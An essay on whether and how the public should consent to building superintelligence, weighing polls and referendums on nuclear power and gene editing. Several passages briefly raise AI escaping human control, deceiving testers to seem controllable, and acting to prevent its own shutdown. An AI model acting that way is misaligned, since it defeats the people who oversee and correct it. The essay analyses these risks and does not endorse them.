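Hibbard wanted an AI that would keep interacting with people, and he accused Yudkowsky of computing a final answer for humanity in advance. The accusation is only partly fair, since Yudkowsky expected the first procedure to be replaced and people to vote directly one day. But he also thought the AI should not argue with people or even show them its reasoning, because they ought to develop their own philosophies. People could disagree with its actions but could not ask it to defend them. Yudkowsky also discouraged his followers from speculating about the outcome. Members of his mailing list could point out problems for free, but had to donate $10 to the institute for 48 hours of arguing about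 the outcome.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin had already raised a deeper difficulty in a 1973 essay on Rawls. He argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, so what people would agree to under better conditions does not count as their consent. Suppose he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he did not know its value, but learned on Tuesday that it was worth far more. A buyer could not make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday merely because he would have agreed on Monday. Yudkowsky's AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more, not less, but the same objection applies. A dealer who is sure that an owner would sell her painting if she understood the art market still has to ask her.

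The best reply is that predicted wishes can guide someone who wants to help, even though they create no contract. Arbital gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when there is only lemonade in the refrigerator. Bringing the lemonade is helpful if the friend would have asked for it had they known what was there. Doctors reason similarly when they treat an unconscious accident victim who would presumably want to live. An AI that acted on people's predicted wishes would probably serve them better than one that acted on its programmers' wishes.

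However, doctors may rely on a prediction in such cases because the patient cannot answer, whereas most people can say whether they want AGI. Yudkowsky accepted a similar limit on what one human may do for another. He wrote that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thought different rules might apply to a superintelligence, because it could predict people's wishes far more reliably. But the builders would have to guess that humanity would want the superintelligence before they had one, and they could check that guess only by using the finished machine.

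## What do people say they want?

The 2011 LessWrong post predicted that most people would never approve self-improving AGI, and used polls about evolution to show why. Pollsters now ask Americans directly whether anyone should build superintelligence, whether AI should be slowed or regulated, and, less often, who should decide. Campaigners and reporters often conflate the answers, although a person can want strict rules without wanting a ban, or want a ban without wanting a referendum.

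### 64% against 5%

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology, released a poll alongside its Statement on Superintelligence. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, reported that 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo.

The firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", which would significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks and could improve its own capabilities. Their views on developing it were as follows.

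| View of superhuman AI | Share |
|---|---:|
| Never develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | about 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |

The 64% combines people who never want superhuman AI with people who would accept it once it was safe. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported the two groups separately and disclosed that FLI funds its publisher. Fortune (2025) reported that the whole 64% wanted no superintelligence until it is provably safe, though nearly half of them had said they never wanted it.

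The 5% is more misleading, because Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) counts only people who chose "as quickly as possible" as supporters of the status quo. Companies were already developing AI through normal business processes, so the 11% who chose that option arguably supported the status quo too. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes FLI's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but his 95% includes that 11% and everyone who was unsure. A fairer comparison is 64% against 16%, which is still four to one.

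FLI surveyed 2,000 Americans, but its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said in the same press release that FLI had asked humanity whether developing these systems was OK, and that the developers had not.

Bryson Gillette also asked about "expert-level AI", which would match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. Opposition was a little lower. 17% said it should never be developed, and another 40% wanted to wait until it was proven safe and controllable. Self-improving AGI falls somewhere between the two descriptions, since it starts at human level but might not stay there. Most respondents (59%) said the prospect of expert-level systems improving themselves without human permission was a good reason not to develop them.

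A year later the same firm polled 1,000 registered voters. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which the survey defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, and that 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over it. The drop from 64% to 58% does not show that opposition fell, because the firm surveyed different kinds of people and asked a different question. In an earlier YouGov poll of 1,118 American voters, 63% wanted regulation that would actively prevent superintelligence, according to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*.

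### Slower, with stricter rules

Support for slowing AI down is broader than support for stopping it. In an Associated Press-NORC poll from autumn 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). FLI's figure is also 64%, but the two figures measure different things, since someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may still want superintelligence eventually.

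Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave adults four options for what American AI companies should do. It found that 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. That same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll of 2,051 adults, found that Americans wanted to slow AI but very few wanted to stop it. Quinnipiac's option to stop was temporary and came with a reason, which may explain why more people chose it.

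Regulation is even more popular. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in February and March 2026 that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development, while the other two in ten preferred to move fast and stay ahead of countries like China.

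Extinction is only one reason for this caution, and probably not the main one. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, while 33% saw a high risk of human extinction (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). A government that protected workers generously might therefore win over some opponents of AGI without making the technology any safer.

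Many people also expect good things from AI. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 45.4% of Americans thought using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, while 34.9% thought it would make life worse. Yet 59.4% agreed that this use of AI would cross boundaries that nobody should cross. In the ABC poll, 57% called AI bad for society, but half called it good for them personally.

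Some polls combine a pause and a permanent ban in one question. In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposed law that would temporarily pause advanced AI and permanently prohibit superintelligence. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported it and 25% opposed. Voters who wanted the pause but not the ban had to accept both or reject both, so the poll did not measure how many voters want superintelligence banned permanently.

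### The same ban at 63% and at 21%

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a research group that campaigns for oversight of AI, asked 1,007 likely voters two questions about almost exactly the same ban. The ban would have made it illegal to build AI more powerful than existing systems until further research had proved such systems safe. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wording and the results.

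| Choice offered | First option | Second option |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Ban or guardrails | 21% | 66% |
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% |

When the alternative was no regulation, 63% of voters chose the ban, but only 21% did when the alternative was guardrails, meaning mandatory safety measures and security standards for the most advanced models. Advocates and opponents of a ban could therefore each truthfully cite a figure that supports their side.

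The voters' answers were consistent. Most seem to have liked guardrails best, a ban second and no regulation least. If a referendum offered only a ban or no regulation, the ban would win, even though two-thirds of voters preferred an option that was not on the ballot. Whoever wrote the question could therefore decide the result by choosing which options to include, without persuading any voters.

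AIPI's description also made the guardrails option very attractive. Companies would have to take measures against extreme risks, including preventing AI from evading human control. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that for a superintelligence, but the question gave voters no reason to doubt that the guardrails would work. Voters who did doubt it might have preferred the ban.

In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, and 8% disagreed. This proposal is close to the ban that only 21% chose over guardrails, since both would prevent companies from building dangerous systems before showing they were safe. But the statement did not mention making anything illegal, and people only had to agree or disagree with it, and few people will disagree that a company should be able to control what it builds.

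Estimates of how many people fear extinction vary just as much. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, while 33% in the ABC poll saw a high risk of extinction. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 5% can reasonably be concerned without calling the risk high. The share who told Quinnipiac they were very concerned, 38%, is much closer to the ABC figure.

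### Scientists before voters

Pollsters have asked much less about whether the public should decide. The answers that make up FLI's 64% concern safety and control, though the figure is sometimes cited as agreement with the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for "strong public buy-in" before the prohibition is lifted. The 64% would include a respondent who wanted scientists to confirm that superhuman AI was safe and companies to then build it without asking anyone.

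Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. The most popular choices were international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations, followed by the companies developing it. No form of public vote was in the top four. FLI reports that around half of adults favoured either kind of scientific organisation. Many Americans therefore seem to hold something like the competent-minority view, though they have in mind a different minority from the companies now building AI.

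Other polls mostly ask people to choose between the government and the companies. In AIPI's survey, 62% preferred safety standards set by the government and 24% preferred standards set by the companies. According to CBS News, Americans wanted companies and the government to manage AI together. The Fox News poll found little agreement on who should regulate it. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* asked who should have the final say in safety disputes between the government and AI companies.

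Polls show widespread distrust of the companies that build and use AI. Quinnipiac found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% the year before. In an April 2025 Pew Research Center study cited by FLI, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

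People can distrust companies without wanting a referendum. Someone who wants a regulator to decide about AGI might be satisfied with a decision that most citizens opposed. But if a majority voted to let scientists decide, that would be a form of consent, provided voters could take the power back.

### How firm are these opinions?

Few people who answer these questions have thought much about superintelligence. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 44% had used AI tools little or not at all, and only about half had thought about AI's long-term effects with any frequency. Many respondents probably formed their opinion of superhuman AI within a minute or two of reading a description of it.

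Some of their answers are hard to reconcile. 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and 64% supported an immediate pause, so at least 37% supported both. These respondents may have wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards. The answers from respondents who worked in AI or machine learning are harder to explain. 52% of them supported unrestricted development, more than in any other group, but heavily regulated development was their most popular approach, so at least a few must have supported both.

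When a poll asks about each policy separately, people can support several at once, which helps explain why 64% backed a pause in FLI's poll and only 30% chose to stop in Quinnipiac's. FLI and AIPI both have a stake in the results. AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* says that Daniel Colson founded AIPI to advocate for oversight of AI. But Quinnipiac and the Associated Press also found large majorities for caution, so that finding did not depend on sponsors who wanted it. AIPI also published the full wording of its questions, including the one in which the ban lost badly.

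Polls can also understate hostility to AI. When the Institute for Family Studies surveyed American voters about AI policy, very few of the respondents' written comments were positive. The institute says its respondents perhaps thought the survey was biased in favour of AI. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, its report on the survey, concludes that many Americans hate AI with a passion that multiple-choice answers don't easily capture.

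Polls disagree about which age group is most worried about AI. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. The ABC poll found young people more negative, with 65% of those under 30 calling AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. The AP-NORC poll also found more concern among people under 30 than those over 60. The AI Policy Institute used volunteers from online panels and surveyed only likely voters, which might explain some of the disagreement. Until the rest is explained, it would be unwise to say much about what young people want.

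Opinions this new can also change quickly. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a short chat with an AI changed many people's minds about British policies, at least for a while. American voters have probably thought less about superintelligence than the British have about their government's policies. A poll gives people no time to hear evidence or argue with one another, so it is a poor guide to what they would say after a long public debate.

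Even a settled opinion may have little effect if people care more about other things. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Donald Trump, 24% said she would have handled AI regulation about the same, the highest share giving that answer for any policy in the survey. This suggests that many voters don't yet connect AI with either party. That may be changing. Gizmodo reports that polling by Blue Rose Research shows AI quickly becoming an important issue, and 74% of voters in AIPI's survey expected it to matter more in future. But politicians know that a voter who opposes superintelligence can still choose a candidate because of food prices.

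### Was the 2011 prediction right?

The 2011 author seems to have been right that most people would refuse if asked today, at least in the United States. None of these polls found a majority in favour of building superintelligence. In FLI's poll, only 16% would have let development go ahead without first confirming that it was safe.

Only 30% said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Another 34% would accept it once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable, and 16% would already go ahead. Together, these two groups make up half of all adults, so the 16% whose views were ambiguous could supply a majority. For many Americans, consent might only require showing that the system was safe, whereas the author thought it would require making billions of people rational. Showing this would still be hard, because people would have to believe whoever told them the system was safe, and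 three-quarters of them distrust the leaders of the companies.

The poll also gives some evidence against the author's explanation that a refusal would come mainly from ignorance. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on 16 questions about what AI can already do. Among those with high scores, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of those with low scores. If ignorance were the main reason for opposition, people with high scores should be less opposed. However, the test included whether AI can deceive people and whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown. Anyone inclined to believe alarming things about AI would get those questions right, so the test may have measured worry as well as knowledge. Self-described experts were more favourable to development.

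The claim was about a majority of the world, but all of these polls are American. Opinion could be quite different in India or China, which together have about eight times as many people as the United States. An American majority against superintelligence is therefore weak evidence about what humanity wants.

The author also expected people to get no say, and most Americans seem to agree. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 67% thought that somebody would develop superhuman AI, and 64% opposed developing it under current conditions. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he was worried about self-driving trucks taking his job. He said he did not know where AI would end up and could do nothing to control it.

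This is also why a poll cannot count as public consent. When 58% of voters told Bryson Gillette they were opposed, no company had to change its plans, and 58% support would not have given any company permission. A random sample of 2,000 people can show what the rest of the country probably thinks, but nobody authorised those people to accept a risk for everyone else.

For the same reason, a poll that shows opposition is not a refusal. People might vote differently after a campaign, or if they knew their answer would decide the matter. But on the majority-approval view, the builders need the approval of a majority, so opponents don't have to prove that the public has refused. The polls also make it harder for companies to claim that people have quietly accepted superintelligence by using chatbots, since many of the same people tell pollsters they don't want it built.

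## What happened when the public was asked about other technologies?

Polls about superintelligence are not binding, but citizens or their representatives have sometimes had the power to stop a technology. A city council in Massachusetts suspended some genetic research while laypeople studied it. Austrians voted on whether to open a nuclear power plant, and the Swiss voted on whether to ban much of genetic engineering. Scientists themselves declared that, without society's agreement, nobody should edit genes that children would inherit. These cases offer some evidence on Bolt's claim that voters would stop every advance out of fear.

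### Nine laypeople in Cambridge

Recombinant DNA research combines genes from different organisms, often inside bacteria. In the 1970s some biologists feared that an altered bacterium might escape from a laboratory and cause disease. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that ranked laboratories from P1 to P4, with the strictest containment at P4.

In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, home of Harvard and MIT, voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. Less dangerous work could continue. The council also set up an Experimentation Review Board to study the hazards and advise it. None of the board's nine members did scientific research, though several worked in public health.

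In January 1977 the board recommended that Cambridge allow P3 research under the NIH guidelines, with some additional restrictions. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard biologists on opposite sides of the dispute, both told The Harvard Crimson that the board's work had impressed them. Meselson might have been less impressed if the board had recommended a ban, but Wald praised the board's "sober judgement" even though he opposed the research.

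The council lifted the moratorium a few weeks later, so researchers lost roughly half a year of P3 work. They also became subject to permanent local rules. According to the National Library of Medicine, these went beyond NIH requirements by giving laboratory technicians seats on the committees that reviewed experiments and by making safety training mandatory for workers. Dahl (1977) reported in *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* that a new citizens' committee was overseeing the research by the end of 1977. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Its universities would probably have attracted the industry anyway, but the rules evidently did not drive it out.

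The danger also turned out to be smaller than many feared. Infectious disease specialists came to agree almost unanimously that the weakened strain of *E. coli* used in most experiments could not colonise a healthy human gut. Congress considered 16 bills to regulate the research and passed none. In hindsight the moratorium may have been unnecessary, but the board did not prolong it out of fear.

The nine members took only about five months to reach a recommendation that specialists on both sides respected, which is encouraging for anyone who thinks laypeople can judge a technical risk. But they had time and a duty to study the question, which most voters in a referendum would not have. Cambridge also never held a public vote. Elected councillors decided, and the moratorium would have failed if one of its five supporters had voted against it.

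### The Austrian plant that never opened

Austria finished building a nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf, near Vienna, before it asked voters whether they wanted one. The plant already had all its permits when Chancellor Bruno Kreisky decided in June 1978 to hold a referendum. According to *The unique features about the Austrian people's No to Zwentendorf NPP*, by the anti-nuclear group PLAGE, the strongest argument for opening the plant was that the country could not waste the money already spent on it.

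Parliament passed a law in July to put the plant into operation, subject to the referendum on 5 November. Voters rejected it by 1,606,308 votes to 1,576,839, or 50.47% to 49.53%, according to Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant's *The year 1978*. The law would have passed if 14,735 of the people who voted no had voted yes.

Party politics could easily have moved that many. According to the House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*, the conservative People's Party supported the plant until 1977 and then turned against it. During the campaign Kreisky hinted that he might resign if he lost. This gave his opponents another reason to vote no, and the House of Austrian History notes that People's Party members then campaigned especially hard. If just 1% of no voters wanted to get rid of Kreisky and would otherwise have voted yes, they decided the result.

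But some Social Democrats presumably voted yes to protect their chancellor, and the trade unions wanted the plant. PLAGE disputes the popular explanation that Austrians were really voting on Kreisky. It points out that this explanation helped pro-nuclear politicians, who could claim they would have won a vote on the merits and argue that Austria should vote again. Nobody can now tell how much of the vote was about Kreisky and how much was about the plant. Kreisky did not resign in the end, and his party won the next election.

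The government had expected a clear yes. It accepted the result anyway, and on 15 December 1978 parliament unanimously banned nuclear power, according to Naturschutzbund's *40 Jahre Zwentendorf*. In March 1985 the owners agreed to liquidate the company, but the argument continued until the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 ended most of the remaining support for nuclear power. Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant's *After the referendum* puts the total cost at 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion.

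A bare majority of Austrian voters stopped a finished, licensed project that the government and the unions wanted. Public consent requires this power to refuse, which is rare. If voters had refused before construction began, Austria would have saved most of the money it spent on the project, and supporters could not have cited that spending as a reason to go ahead.

### A Swiss vote against a ban

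Under Swiss law, a group that collects 100,000 signatures can force a national vote on a constitutional change. Opponents of genetic engineering used this power to propose a ban on making genetically modified animals, releasing genetically modified organisms into the environment, and patenting modified animals and plants. On 7 June 1998, 66.7% of voters rejected the proposal, as Hardmeier and Scheiwiller report in *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmungen vom 7. Juni 1998*. Turnout was 41.3%, so about 28% of eligible voters voted against the ban and 14% for it.

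No canton approved the ban. Support ranged from 15.7% in Valais to 44.2% in Appenzell Ausserrhoden, according to the Swiss Federal Statistical Office's *Initiative pour la protection génétique*. Scientists and drug companies campaigned hard against the ban, and many trade unionists feared for jobs. The Social Democrats backed it, but Gian-Reto Plattner, a Social Democrat in the upper house, called it "fundamentalist" and unusable, according to Jungle World, and organised more than 70 politicians and trade unionists against it. The city of Basel, the centre of the chemical industry, voted 32.7% in favour, almost the same as the country as a whole, although Jungle World described support there as especially weak. In French-speaking Vaud, support was only 16.8%.

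The result counts against the idea that voters always refuse new technology. Two-thirds of these voters declined to stop a technology that frightened many people, though they were not necessarily enthusiastic about all of it. Florianne Koechlin, a leader of the campaign for the ban, told BioWorld that the ban lost mainly because medical issues had dominated the debate. She still believed that a large majority of the Swiss did not want genetically modified food. Since one ballot covered both medicine and farming, a voter who wanted new medicines but not modified crops had to accept both or reject both.

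She seems to have been right. In November 2005 the Swiss voted on agriculture alone, and 55.7% approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops. Before the 1998 vote, the government had also promised stricter rules on genetic engineering, so rejecting the ban did not mean rejecting regulation. American voters in AIPI's poll similarly preferred guardrails to a ban on more powerful AI.

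Austrian voters in 1978 and Swiss voters in 1998 rejected the proposed change, which kept a power plant closed in Austria and laboratories open in Switzerland. If people tend to vote no when they are unsure, AI companies should prefer a referendum on banning AGI, and their opponents should prefer one on permitting it. But Swiss voters approved the moratorium in 2005, so voters don't always reject change.

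### "Broad societal consensus"

Doctors can treat some genetic diseases by editing cells in a patient's body, which does not affect the patient's children. Heritable genome editing alters sperm, eggs or an embryo used to start a pregnancy, so the resulting child may pass the change to descendants. In December 2015 the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington on whether anyone should do this.

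The summit's organising committee wrote in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015) that it would be "irresponsible" to proceed until scientists had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". On this view, even a perfectly safe technique would need society's agreement. The committee noted that genetic changes would be hard to remove from the human population and would not stay within one country. It had no power to enforce either condition, and it did not explain how anyone would recognise a consensus.

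Françoise Baylis, a philosopher who sat on the committee, later tried to explain the phrase. In *Human germline genome editing and broad societal consensus* (Baylis, 2017), she admitted that she had no complete answer, but described how some small communities decide. The Navajo discuss an issue until everyone agrees or the opponents no longer think their view is worth pressing. Quakers look for a shared sense of direction, which some members may accept without fully agreeing. In *Human Genome Editing*, a 2019 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, she added that consensus meant neither unanimity nor majority rule, and that the process might matter most.

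These methods suit people who can meet and expect to go on living together. It is hard to see how eight billion strangers would use them, or why someone who thinks editing embryos is a sin would stop objecting. Alta Charo, a law professor who helped write the American academies' later advice, called a global consensus "simply impossible", whether measured by polls or by votes. She complained that critics used the phrase to demand an indefinite moratorium without describing the consensus that would end it.

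*Human genome editing: how to prevent rogue actors* proposes a weaker aim. It argues that society may never agree on some of these issues, and that this should not halt the process as long as people can take part and be heard. This is more realistic, but it means the process can go ahead without the public's consent if the public has been consulted.

The academies were already moving away from the condition. In February 2017 the two American academies concluded that trials of heritable editing "should be permitted" for compelling reasons and under strict oversight. They called for wider public debate only about enhancement, such as making children taller or stronger. Baylis called this an about-face, because the question for the public was no longer whether to edit embryos but how far to go. In 2018 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, also found that heritable editing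 could be acceptable in some circumstances. It asked for a broad and inclusive debate first, though such a debate could end without agreement.

### After He Jiankui

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He said the edits would make the girls resistant to HIV. Almost everyone condemned him, and many accused him of violating an international consensus. Baylis found that some of these critics meant the laws of various countries, while others meant the opinion of scientists. David Baltimore, who had chaired the 2015 summit, quoted its condition of broad societal consensus.

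Yet a committee under the same chairman left the condition out of the statement it issued that week at a second summit in Hong Kong. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) called He's work irresponsible. It criticised his weak medical reasons, poor study design, failure to protect the participants and secrecy, but not the lack of public agreement. It then proposed a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials. A few weeks later the presidents of three academies called for broad scientific consensus on how to proceed.

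He's experiment therefore made the 2015 condition famous just as its authors were dropping it. Baylis suspected that the real objection was to sharing power with the public. Charo's objection was still serious, because a condition that nobody can define may work as a permanent ban. It would have been better to define the condition than to drop it, for example by requiring explicit approval from each country's legislature. Britain had already done something like this in 2015, when Parliament permitted mitochondrial donation. This technique replaces a small part of an embryo's DNA to prevent certain diseases, and the changes can be inherited.

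Later bodies asked for less than consensus. In 2020, an international commission called for "extensive societal dialogue", though Scully noted in *Heritable human genome editing* (2020) that the commission's report concentrated on scientific and technical matters. The same year, a group of campaigners and scholars used the *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) to call for a "course correction" that would give the public more power.

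At the third summit, in London in 2023, the organisers wrote that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time". According to the Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023), heritable editing must at least be reasonably safe and effective, legal, and subject to rigorous oversight. The organisers noted that the public debate had not concluded, but did not require it to end in agreement. The legality requirement is clearer than the 2015 condition and gives elected legislatures a veto.

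In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene-therapy companies and researchers asked for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable human genome editing. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) said that the world lacked both the safety evidence and the "ethical consensus" to proceed. The organisations' members sell treatments that do not affect later generations, and a scandal over edited babies could damage public trust in those treatments, so caution is also in their interest.

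About 70 countries still ban heritable genome editing, according to Hunt (2026), in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, and China jailed He Jiankui for three years. Japan passed a law in July 2026 that adds criminal penalties from 2027 but still allows basic research, according to the Ukrainian outlet UA.News (2026). South Africa withdrew part of its ethics guidelines after critics asked for wider consultation, and a national dialogue there in October 2026 ended without a decision. No country explicitly permits the practice, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026).

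But commercial pressure is growing. At least two American start-ups, Origin Genomics and Preventive, are working on embryo editing, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). Origin's chief executive, Cathy Tie, hopes to persuade Congress to lift its ban once she has enough safety data. Newer methods can change a single letter of DNA, but they still sometimes alter the wrong gene or miss some of an embryo's cells. If researchers solve these problems, the safety argument against editing will disappear, and governments will have to decide how much public agreement they require.

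### From genes and reactors to AGI

The 2015 condition is a warning for supporters of the Statement on Superintelligence, whose demand for "strong public buy-in" is just as vague. If nobody specifies what counts as buy-in, companies can claim to have it and opponents can keep denying it. Once the technology looks ready, the people who want to use it may replace the condition with a promise to listen to the public.

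Zwentendorf shows what may happen if voters decide late. Supporters of the plant argued that refusing to start it would waste the money already spent, and Austrians voted against it by less than one percentage point. A company that had spent billions on training a self-improving AGI would make the same argument. A reactor is fairly safe until someone starts it, so voters could still prevent the risk after the plant was complete, but a vote on releasing a finished AGI might come too late.

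A city or country has less control over the danger from AGI than over the danger from a laboratory or a power plant, because an AGI could harm its people wherever it was built. Cambridge could regulate the laboratories that most endangered its residents, and Austria could keep its own reactor shut. But neither could protect its people from accidents elsewhere, and in 1986 fallout from Chernobyl reached Austria despite the referendum. If an AGI built in America or China caused human extinction, Austrians would die even if they had voted against building it.

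People can also cross borders to avoid a ban. In 2016 a child was born in Mexico after mitochondrial replacement. A New York clinic had modified the embryo, and the transfer took place in Mexico to avoid American law. Charo now fears "genome-editing tourism". Such travel weakens a ban on embryo editing but doesn't make it useless, because each case directly affects only one family. But a ban on AGI might fail completely if a single company moved to a country that allowed it.

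Mistakes with genes also spread slowly. A person with one edited copy of a gene has a 50% chance of passing it to each child. If couples have two children on average and the edit does not affect survival, one carrier leaves an average of one carrier in the next generation, some 25 or 30 years later. The change is hard to remove, but governments have decades to respond before many people carry it. They had time to punish He and tighten their laws after his experiment. They might not have time to respond if one illegal AGI escaped human control.

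Some technologies that are irreversible now may become easier to undo. The bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that ways of reversing genetic edits would weaken the case for prohibiting them, according to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical...* (2026). Similarly, the case for requiring a majority before building AGI would be weaker if people could reliably shut it down. But they would need good evidence that they could do so before they built it, and an AI that understood how it was being tested might appear controllable until it was too late.

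People also gave up less by waiting in most of these cases. Austria could get electricity from other sources. Many couples who carry a genetic disease can already have healthy children by testing embryos and choosing an unaffected one, so heritable editing would help only the rare couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. Bostrom hopes superintelligence will cure most diseases and reverse ageing, and nothing available today can do either. If he is right about the benefits, a long ban on AGI could lead to far more deaths than a long ban on embryo editing.

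It is also easier to check whether a nuclear plant is running than whether an AI is improving itself. Nobody could have operated Zwentendorf secretly for long. The largest AI models need data centres that are about as hard to hide as a power plant, but an inspector outside the building cannot tell whether its computers are answering customers' questions or training a successor. This makes AGI more like embryo editing, which is hard to detect because it needs only a laboratory and willing parents. Most of the world learned about He's experiment only after the twins had been born.

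## How could the public be asked?

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence and sets two conditions for lifting it. Scientists must broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the project must have "strong public buy-in". The statement does not define public buy-in, which leaves open whose agreement counts, how many people must agree, how anyone would measure their agreement and who would announce the result.

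In the press release for the Statement, Hardin wrote that superintelligence "sorely lacks" buy-in, and cited the Future of Life Institute's poll of Americans. This suggests that polls could serve as the test. If one poll can show that buy-in is missing, a later one could presumably show that the public has given it. A ban that protects everyone on Earth would then depend on the answers of a couple of thousand people in one country. AI companies could also pay for their own polls.

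"Strong" probably means more than 51%. If it means two-thirds, the builders would need consent from about 180 million American adults or about 3.9 billion adults worldwide. Even if they reached the worldwide total, nearly everyone in one country could have refused. The threshold and the way of counting consent across countries would have to be chosen before anyone knew the result, because afterwards each side would favour whichever rule let it win.

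Some signatories may care much less about the second condition, public buy-in, than the first. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, described the Statement in the same release as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". But under the Statement's wording, a system that satisfied every safety measure would still need public buy-in.

### A vote by everyone

A referendum is the most direct way to ask, and it can stop a project if the law makes the result binding. It includes every adult citizen who wants to vote. It can also be quick. Austria voted on its nuclear plant less than five months after the chancellor decided to hold a referendum.

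Britain's 2016 referendum cost the state roughly £130 million, or about £3 for each registered voter. At that price, a vote by the world's 5.8 billion adults would cost about £17 billion. A bigger obstacle than money is that no institution has the power to call a world referendum, and many governments do not hold free votes even on their own affairs. National referendums are more realistic, but each would bind only one country, and people in countries that held none would have no say.

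The ballot would also need more than two options. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between a ban, guardrails and no regulation, two at a time, the ban won or lost depending on the alternative. In Switzerland, when parliament puts a counter-proposal beside a citizens' initiative, voters may approve both and then choose which should take effect if both pass. A ballot on AGI could offer a ban and a licensing scheme in the same way, so that whoever wrote the question could not get their preferred result by leaving out the option the public favours.

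### Two bills to ban it

Legislators can also refuse on the public's behalf. On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the British Parliament to ban superintelligence. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the bill with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as any AI that can seriously damage national security because it can overcome or evade the armed forces, government, intelligence services and police. The definition does not compare AI with human intelligence. The draft also bans some of the steps towards such a system, including automated AI research. This means AI that does a substantial part of AI research and sets or influences the aims or methods without a person approving them in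 advance at each main stage. Anyone who intentionally did this could go to prison for life, and a company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

Self-improving AGI would therefore be illegal in Britain long before release. This gives a clear answer on which stage a decision should cover and avoids the danger of voting on a finished system.

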